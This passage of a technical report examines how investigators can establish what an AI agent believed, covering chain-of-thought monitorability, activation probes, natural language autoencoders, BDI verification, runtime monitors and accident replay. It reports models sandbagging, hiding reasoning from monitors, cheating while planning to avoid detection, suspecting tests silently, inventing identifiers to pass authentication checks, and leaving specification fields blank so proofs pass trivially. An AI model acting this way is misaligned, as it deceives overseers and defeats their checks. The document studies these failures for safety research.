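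A model's answers are a worse guide to how strongly it holds a belief. MASK reduces every answer to a position. An investigator could ask for a probability instead, but no payment scheme makes the honest probability the model's best reply. An answer also doesn't show that the information influenced the action.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before an answer or action. Its advantages over an interview as evidence are that the model writes it before acting and that later steps can draw on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, called chains of thought a unique opportunity for safety because people can look in the text for an intent to misbehave. It also warned that the opportunity might not last. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought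 monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and final answers.

How good the evidence is depends on what an investigator wants from it. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, distinguish faithful reasoning, which reflects the computation that produced the output, from monitorable reasoning, which a reader can use to predict some property of the agent's behaviour. A model doing long multiplication may skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The text is then not completely faithful, but a reader who also knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it.

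OpenAI cares mainly about monitorability, because its aim is to catch misbehaviour. Someone investigating what an agent believed has more reason to care about faithfulness. Suppose an agent runs a dangerous command and its reasoning never mentions the danger. It may have taken the danger for granted, as the other model did with 2 × 2 = 4, or it may never have considered it. A monitor that understands the command can stop it in either case, but the agent could have acted knowing the risk only in the first.

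#### Testing for unmentioned influences

Researchers can check whether a model leaves out something that influenced it. They change one thing in its prompt, such as adding a hint, and see whether its behaviour changes and whether its reasoning reveals why. This is one of three types of test in Guan, Wang and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability*. The effect of the change is

*p*₁ − *p*₀

where *p*₁ is how often the behaviour occurs with the change and *p*₀ is how often it occurs without it.

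For example, suppose an agent deletes a log file in 8 of 30 runs normally, and in 20 of 30 when its prompt mentions that an inspector will read the log. The mention raises the deletion rate by 0.67 − 0.27 = 0.40. If mentioning the inspector never prevents a deletion, then it caused 0.40/0.67, or 60%, of the 20 deletions. The agent would have deleted the file anyway in the other 40%. So if the reasoning in one of those 20 runs doesn't mention the inspector, the agent may have hidden its reason, or it may have had a different one.

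Chance can also make a change appear to have an effect when it has none. With 30 runs in each group, the behaviour will often be slightly more common in one group by luck, so about half of the changes that do nothing will appear to have a positive effect. Guan and colleagues found that this had distorted one of their own results. In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can, the model had mostly stopped sandbagging by late in training. Its reasoning seemed to become less revealing because the researchers were still checking it for admissions of sandbagging.

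They solve this by using 18 of the 30 runs in each group to decide whether the effect is clearly larger than chance would produce, and the other 12 to measure it. An investigator who replays an accident with fifty different edits, then reports the one that changed the agent's behaviour the most, has the same problem and could solve it the same way.

#### Why silence is becoming weaker evidence

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) gives the most direct warning about written reasoning. It studies two indirect measures: how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. A model with enough control could keep incriminating thoughts out of the text.

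Models that predict ordinary text better after their initial training are also better at reasoning without writing it down, and some architectural changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

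This differs from earlier findings. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* tested whether models could follow rules about their own reasoning, such as reasoning about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answer. More reinforcement learning made models worse at controlling their reasoning. The later study may have covered different models or kinds of training, but the earlier result is no longer much reason for optimism.

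Other evidence supports this. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, sees several of the properties that make models monitorable weakening, some faster than it anticipated.

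Training might reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. The method was tested on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for instance because earlier training had taught the model to hide things from a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. However, reasoning can be informative about an output without covering its risks. For example, "Next I will upload the package" predicts the action but doesn't show whether the model was aware that the package could harm someone.

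If a model wrote before acting that the target might be a real company, that is good evidence of what it believed and when. Failure to mention the danger is much weaker evidence that the model was unaware of it, and an investigator can conclude less from it than a year ago because models are now better able to reason without writing. Written reasoning can also show roughly how confident a model was, as when it calls something "almost certainly" a simulation, though nobody has shown that such phrases match the model's internal confidence.

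Even when a model explicitly acknowledges a fact, it may not have used that fact in choosing its action. In Anthropic's replays of the PyPI attack, Claude Mythos 5 wrote more about possible harm but acted much the same, so its words alone would have been a poor guide to why it behaved as it did.

### Probes, and why a correct reading doesn't show use

Activations are the best evidence of when a model held a belief, because the model computes them at each token. An investigator can apply a probe at the last token before a dangerous action and get a reading for that moment. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. Probes have worked well on some narrower matters, such as reading the positions of the pieces from a network that plays the board game Othello.

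A probe's output is easy to misread as the model's degree of belief. Many probes produce a number between 0 and 1, and a reading of 0.9 may mean only that the probe assigns a 90% probability to its classification of the activations, not that the model thinks a danger is 90% likely. If a model firmly believes that the risk of harm is one in ten, a probe for how likely the harm is should give a low reading, and a probe for whether the model has noticed any risk should give a high one. To treat readings as degrees of belief, researchers would have to show that they obey the rules of probability and score well as forecasts.

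The greatest weakness of a probe is that it can read information the model doesn't use. Suppose a language model drives the crossing robot and receives a written description of each scene. In all of the probe's training examples, two of the model's activations, *u* and *v*, are both 1 if the description mentions a person and both 0 if it doesn't. The model enters the crossing whenever *v* is below 0.5, and *u* has no effect on anything.

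A probe that reads only *u* will be right about every example. Now suppose the model receives a long, cluttered description for which *u* is 1 as usual, but *v* stays at 0. The probe correctly reports a person, and the robot enters. A report that "the model knew someone was there" would be right that the network contained the information, but it would wrongly suggest that the model acted in spite of it. Like the warning in the maintenance log, the information was present but was not used in making the choice.

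The investigator can find this out by changing the numbers and running the model again. Setting *u* to 0 does not stop the robot from entering, but setting *v* to 1 makes it wait. Accuracy on the training examples could not have revealed this difference, because *u* and *v* were always equal in those examples.

Marks and Tegmark ran this kind of test on real models. They asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, then changed the activations that seemed to represent a statement as true so that they represented it as false. If this change systematically makes the model's answers worse, that is evidence that the model was using those activations to represent truth.

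That still covers only what a model says about a statement. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate a broader test with a hypothetical example in which someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Normally the model recommends the umbrella. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was using that belief to give advice as well as to answer questions about umbrellas. Researchers could run an equivalent test on an agent by lowering its signal for danger just before an action it would normally refuse, then checking whether it takes the action.

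Even if altering an agent's activations changes its action, those activations may represent something other than the belief in question. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, three methods of altering Llama-3.3-70B's activations raised its honesty on the MASK benchmark from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The changes probably made the model's statements match its beliefs more often, without changing the beliefs themselves. Similarly, amplifying a "danger" signal might just make an agent more cautious about everything.

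An investigator can reduce this problem with two controls. A push of the same size in a random direction should not have the same effect. If it does, the original push may just have confused the agent. The original push also should not change what the agent does when the danger is irrelevant.

If the action stays the same, the model may not use the information, or it may use it at a different layer or hold a second copy that the researchers did not change. It may also have taken the information into account and acted the same way anyway. To separate this last possibility from the others, an investigator can repeat the test with less at stake for the agent, as with the robot that waited for people when it had plenty of time but not when it was late.

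### Turning activations into text

A probe answers only the question for which someone trained it. If nobody thought to train a probe for "this is a test", no probe will reveal that the model suspected one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that doesn't need a question in advance. It uses two further language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

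1. The verbaliser receives one list of activations and writes a short description of it in ordinary language.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the original activations.
3. Training rewards both for making the recovered activations as close as possible to the originals.

The reconstructor can recover the activations from a description only if the description contains information about them. Researchers score the reconstruction by the fraction of variance it explains, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

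Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it and found signs that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a case where Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while the method's descriptions showed it thinking about how to avoid detection. A model's written reasoning can leave out thoughts like these.

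Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare such readings with the truth, because the model's beliefs are unobservable, so they check the readings indirectly. Suspicion of being tested appears in the descriptions more often for transcripts of tests than for real conversations, and less often after researchers rewrite a test to make it more realistic. These results are good evidence that the readings follow something real on average, but weaker evidence about any single reading, which is usually all that an accident provides.

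Other evidence can sometimes support a particular reading. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

#### Descriptions that are wrong

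The descriptions also contain made-up claims, such as a false mention of a particular king when the model is reading about a historical dynasty. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, in Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the general theme of a text were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. "Plausible" here means true of the text the model was reading, which is easier to check than whether a claim is true of the model's computation. An investigator might therefore put some trust in "the model is thinking about a test" and very little in "the model thinks the server at this address belongs to the exercise". Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

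A more basic worry is that training doesn't reward truth. Before the main training, the verbaliser learns to write descriptions by imitating Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much these guesses matter, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The first experiment added a sentence to every guess calling for the destruction of Carthage. The main training removed this sentence completely from the verbaliser's descriptions within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

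Training also removed nearly every trace of a love of Carthage that Claude had added to the wording of its guesses. It was much less effective at removing false guesses. When Claude deliberately made its guesses false, 99.3% of the verbaliser's claims were still implausible after training, yet the system explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as the 70% for the normal version. In the normal version, the share of claims that were plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% with training.

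A reconstructor can recover activations even from false descriptions, so a high reconstruction score doesn't show that a description is true. One likely reason is that false descriptions still usually quote the last token correctly, and most of the reconstruction depends on that quote. The false claims may also follow a pattern that the reconstructor learns to decode. These results come from one small model with limited training data. Anthropic's larger system produces far more plausible claims, but its reconstruction score, 0.61, was lower than those of both small systems.

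#### Editing a description

The method also allows a test of use. Asked to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", Opus 4.6 normally rhymes with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description so that it referred to a mouse, and gave both versions to the reconstructor. The difference between the two results, Δ, is a direction in the model's activations that roughly means "mouse instead of rabbit". They then replaced the original activations *h* with

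*h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a list of numbers, treated as an arrow, and α sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

So the description had identified a plan that influenced what the model wrote next. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were garbled. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstructor may recover it imperfectly. If a similar edit, from "this is a simulation" to "this is a real company", failed to stop an agent's attack, any of these could explain the failure, so an investigator couldn't infer that the agent would have attacked a company it believed was real.

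Other tools may help confirm a reading. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary work on the "J++ lens", which reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers by a different method. If the lens and a verbaliser both found "simulation" at the same token, the agreement would be more convincing than either result alone, although both could still be detecting a word in the prompt rather than a belief about it.

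In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that investigations into misaligned behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into them. The company now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Some false alarms from a monitor are acceptable if people check them, but a finding that a particular agent knew it was endangering someone needs a higher standard of evidence. For now, a description of the agent's activations is more useful for suggesting what to test than for establishing what the agent knew.

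## Adding an explicit, checkable belief record to learned systems

To verify what an agent believed, a checker must be able to read the agent's beliefs, and the agent's choices must depend on those beliefs. Tools for reading a network's activations don't yet supply such beliefs reliably. Engineers can instead build a system around the network that keeps its own list of beliefs, or at least controls which actions the network can take.

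Work on such systems is at an early stage. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing what language-model agents do. They found no method that gives firm guarantees while also scaling to long, open-ended tasks and leaving the agent useful. They gave their lowest rating to the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims, meaning further studies will probably produce substantially different figures.

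### Letting a BDI program decide

The most cautious design keeps learned components out of the decision-making. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose this design in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores. Neural networks do narrow jobs like recognising objects in camera images, and a BDI agent makes the high-level decisions from the resulting beliefs. All the robot's information goes to a "Central Executive", which contains the BDI agent and an "Explainer". The Explainer stores the raw sensor data, the beliefs the agent formed from them, and which plan the agent chose and why.

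In Luckcuck and colleagues' example, a rover is driving from waypoint A to waypoint B when it comes to believe an obstacle is ahead, so it goes to C instead. If an operator asks why, the Explainer can report the belief and the rule against collisions, and show the camera image so that the operator can check the belief. The Explainer could also have the agent try out an instruction without moving, to find out what would stop it from obeying. An investigator could use this to find out what the robot would have done if it had held a different belief. The researchers had proposed this architecture but not yet built it.

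AJPF can check the decision-maker because it is a BDI program. The proof covers the program and its belief list, but not the camera network. If a network produces the crossing robot's belief `clear`, developers can't learn what the belief means by reading code, although they could for the satellite's `broken`. They have to test how often the network outputs `clear` when someone is there.

ChatBDI, one of the systems in *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), connects a language model to agents written in the BDI language Jason so that people can talk to them in ordinary sentences. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (2025), the language model writes new plans for the agent. The model checker AJPF verifies only the plans that exist when it runs, so each new plan requires another check.

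Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) proposed repeated verification for a similar problem in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*. Their Mars rover would notice when an action stopped working as expected, learn a new description of the action and repair its plans, and AJPF would then verify the result again. They acknowledged that the learning algorithm could not be verified directly. Repeated verification may suit a rover that changes its plans once a week, but it won't suit an agent that writes a plan every few seconds, since the largest satellite check took over an hour.

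Another system in the survey, NatBDI, represents beliefs in ordinary language. A plan's guard is also a sentence, and a language-inference model determines whether the agent's beliefs entail it. Anyone can read these beliefs, but they are much harder to verify. Whether "a figure is standing near the kerb" entails "the crossing is not clear" depends on a neural network's output, so a model checker would have to allow for both possible answers.

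### Letting the language model do anything

The opposite approach leaves the decisions to the language model and verifies the ordinary program around it. This program, called the wrapper, either carries out or blocks each action the model outputs.

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) treat the language model as a procedure that may return any action of the types the wrapper accepts. In BDI verification, the random-percept method had the model checker send arbitrary inputs to a known decision-maker. The paper applies the same method to a known gate, which receives requests from an arbitrary decision-maker.

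They verified PocketFlow, a small framework for building language-model agents, against three rules: the agent may read files only inside one folder, may call only approved tools, and must stop after a set number of steps. The proof works as follows:

1. Write a simple model of the wrapper, and prove that it obeys the rules for every possible sequence of requests.
2. Write a detailed model of how the wrapper operates, and prove that each of its steps matches a step of the simple model, with the same request and a corresponding effect.
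3. Conclude, one step at a time, that no sequence of requests can make the detailed model break the rules.

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, then took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to verify each path through the agent's program.

The theorem assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through the wrapper. A similar assumption failed in the Anthropic incidents, when a misconfiguration left internet access open. The guarantee also provides little protection if an approved tool is a general command line, because the model can do almost anything through it.

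Moon and Varshney also found that a proof could succeed without checking anything. When the language model writing a specification could see the agent's code, and the template had no suitable field for one of the agent's effects, the model left the nearest field blank. This made the rule about that field trivially true, so the specification passed all three of their quality checks. A BDI robot that never stores `person` passes its safety check for the same reason.

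This kind of proof does not depend on the language model's beliefs, goals or concealed information, so it is a stronger safeguard than a BDI result. For the same reason, it provides no evidence about the model's knowledge. Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude truthfulness and deception from the proof's scope.

#### AgentVerify

Fang (2026), in *AgentVerify*, also treats the language model as a component that may choose anything, but checks rules about the order of events:

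1. Small pieces of code in the wrapper record an event whenever the agent calls a tool, uses its memory or deals with a human.
2. A function converts each event into one of about 120 states, according to the kind of event, the operation and the resource involved.
3. An engineer chooses rules from a library of 23 templates. One of them requires that whenever the agent calls a high-risk tool, a human approved the call at the previous step.
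4. During the run, a monitor checks 14 of the rules. When an event creates an obligation, the monitor sets a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it.
5. After the run, a model checker looks for violations of all 23 rules in the complete record.

In the experiments, Fang checked recorded runs one at a time, so a pass proves only that one recorded sequence of events obeyed the rules, not that the agent always will. In principle, a model checker could explore every choice the language model might make.

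Fang tested several methods on 15 artificial scenarios that each contained a violation, and on safe versions of them. The check after the run found 13 of the 15 violations. A simpler method that checked conditions on each action separately found 12, and the difference was not statistically significant. The monitor found only one, and missed all six that human reviewers had labelled catastrophic, because the violations extended over more steps than its deadlines allowed. Recording events added less than 0.5% to the agent's running time. Dantas and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias, and 15 scenarios are too few to support a firm conclusion.

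One of Fang's templates forbids deceptive answers to human questions. The formula is easy to write, but someone has to specify which answers are deceptive, just as someone had to specify for AJPF when the distance to the next car was `safe`. Whether an answer is deceptive normally depends on what the model believed when it answered. The template therefore assumes that there is already a way to read the model's beliefs.

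### Checking rules before each action

A wrapper can also check rules while the agent is running and intervene before it acts. Dantas and colleagues consider this the most mature way of enforcing safety. Here are three of the systems they review:

| System | Method | Reported result | Reported running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | When a chosen event occurs, tests a condition and can block the action | Prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents | Milliseconds per rule |
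| Agent-C | Stops the model from generating a tool call that would break a rule about the order of actions | GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6% | Not measured |
| ProbGuard | Uses past runs to estimate how likely a violation is, and warns early | Household agents' unsafe behaviour fell by 65%, and they completed 80.4% of tasks | Not measured |

These systems can establish that a permitted action obeys the rules, given the information available to the checker. The guarantee covers only one action or a short sequence, because the checker can't examine actions the agent hasn't generated yet.

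Blocking an agent's unsafe actions doesn't necessarily lead it to complete tasks safely. In one study of simulated customer service, a monitor stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. This was mainly because blocked agents made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks. The study used only two fairly small models. Agent-C's results suggest that offering the agent a permitted alternative helps.

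A language model that invents an identifier to pass one check might also write a false entry in a belief record to pass another. Suppose a rule lets the crossing robot start crossing only if its language model has written `clear`. The rule ensures that the entry appears before every crossing, but it can't ensure that the entry is true.

Training can make an agent follow such rules more often. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy, 2026) used rules about sequences of tool calls as a reward. On new patterns, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5, even when the tools had unfamiliar names. But if the reward depends only on whether `clear` appears before `enter`, training will encourage the model to write `clear` whether or not anyone is there.

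The rules also have to mean what their writers intended. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language. Of the translations, 96.1% were grammatical but only 24.8% had the right meaning. Newer models are much better at this, but formal checking can still lose information. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 translated plans into a form that a model checker could test. The checker's verdicts had an F1 score of 96.3%, a measure that penalizes both rejecting valid plans and accepting invalid ones. Asking GPT-5 directly whether each plan was valid gave a score of 99.65% in about a third of the time. Some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan.

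### Keeping a record beside the conversation

None of these wrappers tracks what the agent has accepted as true. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for conversations. A language model, the Interpreter, classifies each utterance under one or more of eight operations, such as observing a fact, proposing a hypothesis, or revising an earlier claim. An ordinary program then updates a map of claims. Each claim has links to the claims it depends on and a label showing whether it still stands.

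In one example, a team chooses software for editing documents together, partly because it assumes the documents will stay short. If the team later withdraws that assumption, the program follows the links from it and flags the choice of software. It does not flag a separate decision about who can access the documents. To check a new statement, the program finds its entry in the map and accepts the statement only if that entry and everything it depends on still stand.

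He and his colleagues prove that withdrawing a claim flags exactly the claims that have a recorded chain of links to it. The search takes less than a microsecond after 2,000 turns of conversation. But the proof covers only the links in the map, so if the Interpreter fails to record that a decision rested on an assumption, the program won't flag the decision when that assumption is withdrawn.

A record like this could have helped with the Anthropic incidents. A good record would show when Claude Opus 4.7 began to assume that a real company was part of the exercise, what that assumption was based on, and which later steps relied on it. But the Interpreter could only have recorded reasons that the model wrote down.

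Making beliefs explicit may also help the model itself detect mistakes. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) describes a small test that gave a language model a formal vocabulary for beliefs, desires and intentions. The vocabulary helped the model expose contradictions only some of the time.

### When the record and the network disagree

Suppose that the crossing robot now has two parts. A language model receives a description of each scene and writes either `clear` or `person` in a record. A short BDI program reads the record and enters only if it contains `clear`. The manufacturer lets the language model write anything, and uses AJPF to prove

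□ (A enter → B clear)

with the formula corrected, as before, to cover only the beliefs that the robot held when it chose to enter.

Suppose the language model writes `clear`, and the robot enters the crossing and hits someone. Investigators apply a probe to the model's activations from just before it wrote the entry, and the probe indicates a person. The proof is still valid, and the program did act on a stored belief that the crossing was clear. But the network may have contained information that the crossing wasn't clear.

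One possible explanation is that the probe is wrong, as such readings often are. Another is that the network detected the person, but that information didn't reach the computation that produced the entry. In that case, the robot resembles the one that read "person" but hadn't updated its beliefs, and the closest legal grade is negligence.

The third possibility is that the information did reach that computation, and the model wrote `clear` anyway because this was the only way to get the robot across. The entry would then have served to permit the crossing, not to report what the model had detected. The model would effectively have decided to cross when it wrote `clear`, despite having information about the danger, and the BDI program would have relied on a false entry.

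AJPF returns the same verdict in all three cases because the formula refers only to the record. A manufacturer could cite the proof as evidence that its robot never knowingly endangers anyone, but the proof shows this only for the BDI program, and the robot also includes the language model.

### Tying the record to the choice

One way to make the belief record determine an agent's actions is to give the deciding component no other information. If that component also makes no random choices, it will always choose the same action given the same record. A warning missing from the record can't affect its decision. Engineers can prove this by examining how the components are connected, without understanding what happens inside them.

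The crossing robot already has this design, but the problem still occurred because the component that writes the record can control the decision. Designers can reduce this risk by leaving out of the language model's input whether the robot is late and how the entries will be used. They can also train the model only on the accuracy of its entries. If they instead train both components together to make more deliveries, `clear` may gradually come to mean "worth the risk".

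If the deciding component is a language model, the record should use a fixed list of terms, because the wording of free text can carry information beyond the stated belief. For example, the model writing the record might put "clear" for an empty crossing and "all clear" for one it is uncertain about. A checker that treats the two phrases as the same belief would miss the difference, but the deciding model might respond to it.

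A fixed list of terms makes the robot less capable. With only `clear` and `person`, the robot can't slow down for a ball rolling into the road, even if the camera network has learned that a child often follows. The designers could add terms for balls, ice, dogs and flashing lights, but 20 yes-or-no terms have over a million combinations, and there will still be situations that nobody thought to name.

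The loss depends on the task. In one of He and colleagues' tests, which asked about a long list of facts that often changed, the answering model read only the relevant entries from the record. When the test supplied the updates in a structured form, accuracy on the simpler questions rose from 46–95%, depending on the model, to 94–98%. The prompts were 97 to 174 tokens long, compared with up to 114,500 for the full text. For open-ended conversations, however, the researchers gave the model passages from the original conversation along with a list of withdrawn claims. These tests measured answers to questions, so they don't show how much worse an agent would act if it could see only its record.

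A less restrictive design would let the model see everything but require it to name the entries that justify each action. The wrapper would refuse the action if any of those entries had been withdrawn. This should preserve most of the model's ability, but the model might choose an action first and look for a justification afterwards. To test for this, engineers could remove a named entry, along with the evidence for it elsewhere in the prompt, and see whether the model still requests the same action.

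Designers could also use the probe while the robot is running, and make the robot wait whenever the record contains `clear` but the probe indicates a person. An unreliable probe is less of a problem here than in an investigation, because a false alarm only delays the robot briefly. But training the network to avoid these disagreements would be risky. The network might learn to write `person` more often when someone is there, but it might instead learn to represent people in a way the probe can't detect.

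## Establishing what an agent believed in one particular incident

A model checker covers every run that a system allows, but an accident inquiry concerns one past run. A proof about all runs can still establish what the agent believed in that one. If AJPF has proved that the crossing robot always believes `clear` when it enters, then the robot believed `clear` when it entered in the incident, as long as the perception model allows the inputs it actually received. If the proof failed, the investigator knows only that the robot *can* enter without that belief, and still has to find out whether it did in the incident.

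### What an investigator needs

To establish a stored belief, the investigator needs either a log of the agent's beliefs or an exact replay. A replay runs the same version of the program from the same starting memory, with the same inputs at the same times and the same random numbers. Replay is fairly easy for a BDI program. A language model normally picks each token at random from the probabilities it has computed, so a second run soon diverges from the first. But an investigator with the full transcript can feed the original tokens back in and recover very nearly the same activations.

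A perfect recording shows what the agent observed, but determining its available knowledge also requires a model of every other run that could have produced the same observations.

To find out whether the agent could use its information, an investigator needs runs that differ from the real one only in that information, or as close to that as possible. Since those runs never happened, the investigator has to either create them by rerunning the agent with edited inputs or prove how the agent would have responded. Both methods require a copy of the agent.

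### When the log is incomplete

Take the robot that sounds its horn and drives on if it believes `person` and is late. If it believes `person` and is on time, it waits. Suppose that it has hit someone, and that its log contains some of its actions but none of its readings or beliefs. Whether it believed `person` when it entered depends on which runs fit the log:

| What the log contains | Runs that fit | Did it believe `person`? |
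|---|---|---|
| It entered | Read "clear", on time or late; read "person", late | In some |
| It entered without sounding its horn | Read "clear", on time or late | In none |
| It sounded its horn and entered | Read "person", late | In every one |

A model checker can produce these findings if the investigator checks two formulas that include the log as a condition. The first is "if the run matches the log, the robot believed `person` when it entered", and the second replaces "believed" with "did not believe". If only the first passes, the finding is "in every run that fits". If only the second passes, it is "in none", and if both fail, it is "in some". If both pass, no run in the model fits the log, so the model or the log is wrong.

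The investigator now reasons from the log as an agent in epistemic model checking reasons from its observations. New log entries can only rule out runs, so a result of "every" or "none" stays the same when more records are found, while "some" may change to either. This holds only if the entries are true and the model includes the run that actually happened. One false entry can rule out that run, and the checker may then return "none" for a belief that the robot did hold.

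### Recorders

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously record what the robot senses and relevant data about its internal state. For a BDI agent, this record could include the belief list and the chosen plan.

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The logs are meant to help people identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The Act doesn't require a record of what a system believed, and for a neural network it isn't obvious what such a record would contain. It might be more useful to require companies to preserve the network and all its inputs and outputs, so that investigators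 could recompute its activations and test how it responds to different information.

### Putting questions to a program

Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, treat an inquiry as a cross-examination. An investigator asks what a program did, what it might have done and what it would have done in other circumstances, and a solver proves each answer. It works like this:

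1. The investigator picks the critical moment and writes the logged inputs as a formula, such as "the other car's position is 1.376 and its right turn signal is on".
2. To ask about other circumstances, the investigator changes or loosens part of the formula, for instance to "its turn signal is in any position". Call the result φ. A second formula, *F*, describes the real situation, which the question excludes.
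3. A tool runs the program with unknowns in place of the loosened values. Wherever the program could branch, the tool follows each branch that some value would lead to. It joins the results into one formula, Π, which links inputs to decisions.
4. A solver answers the question about a decision β, such as "the car moves".

For "would the program have done β?", the solver checks whether

(φ ∧ ¬*F* ∧ Π) → β

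is true for all values. For "might it have done β?", it looks for values that make φ, ¬*F*, Π and β true together. When a "would" fails or a "might" succeeds, the solver also returns a concrete scenario, which can suggest the next question.

Here is the method applied to the crossing robot. The log contains the reading "clear". The investigator loosens this to "clear" or "person" and excludes what really happened, which leaves "person". The formula for the program is

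(reading "clear" ∧ enters) ∨ (reading "person" ∧ waits)

No values make both "reading 'person'" and "enters" true, so the robot could not have entered after that reading. The investigator has therefore proved that a report of a person would have changed the robot's choice.

#### Three cars

Judson and colleagues tested the method on a simulated crash. A self-driving car perceived that another car was signalling a right turn, and it entered the intersection without having the right of way. The other car went straight on, and they collided. The researchers trained three versions of the self-driving car by reinforcement learning. The "standard" version received heavy penalties for crashes, the "impatient" one received rewards only for speed, and the "pathological" one received large rewards for crashing. All three entered the intersection in the original situation, so the crash itself couldn't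 distinguish them, but two questions did:

| Car | Would it always have moved, whatever the other car's signal? | And if the other car had also been elsewhere within a certain range? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No |
| Impatient | Yes | Yes |
| Pathological | Yes | No |

Each answer about the signal took under eight seconds. The answers about position took two to five minutes because the program had 19 possible paths instead of three.

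These answers prove what the cars would do, but the labels are interpretations. The solver proves that the pathological car sometimes waits. The investigator interprets the waiting as an attempt to lure another car into its path, and here the researchers already knew what they had trained the car to do.

On the definition used here, the impatient car did not knowingly take the risk. The definition requires that information about the risk could affect the choice, and in the scenarios tested, nothing about the other car's signal or position could change the impatient car's decision. Judson and colleagues describe the car as driving with reckless indifference, but if anyone was reckless, it was whoever rewarded the car only for speed.

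The method examines the whole program, including the ordinary code around the learned part. In another test, a program expected a patient's height and weight in metric units but received inches and pounds, so it classified the patient as low risk. In about four seconds, the solver found that some weight would have produced a high-risk result. The mistake makes the body-mass index about 700 times too small, so that weight was presumably absurdly high, which would have led an investigator to the bug.

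#### What the method assumes

Judson and colleagues assume that the log is accurate and that the program they examine is the one that was running. They handle only programs that make no random choices, and they leave deep neural networks to future work. Each question covers a single decision and assumes that the surroundings don't change while the program makes it. The method also lets each input vary independently, so a question about several inputs can include combinations that never occur. A "yes" to a "would" question still holds, because the scenarios it covers include the real ones. A "yes" to a "might" question could rest on an impossible scenario, but the investigator can inspect the one that the solver returns.

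They argue that a formal method is in one sense a better witness than a person because, unlike the car, people can lie. That seems right about the program but less clearly right about the log, particularly when the agent can write to it.

### What Claude believed about its surroundings

Nobody can yet question a large language model in this way, so investigators use weaker evidence. For its September assessment, Anthropic used four kinds: the models' written reasoning, their answers to questions inserted into the transcripts, reruns from edited transcripts, and readings of their activations.

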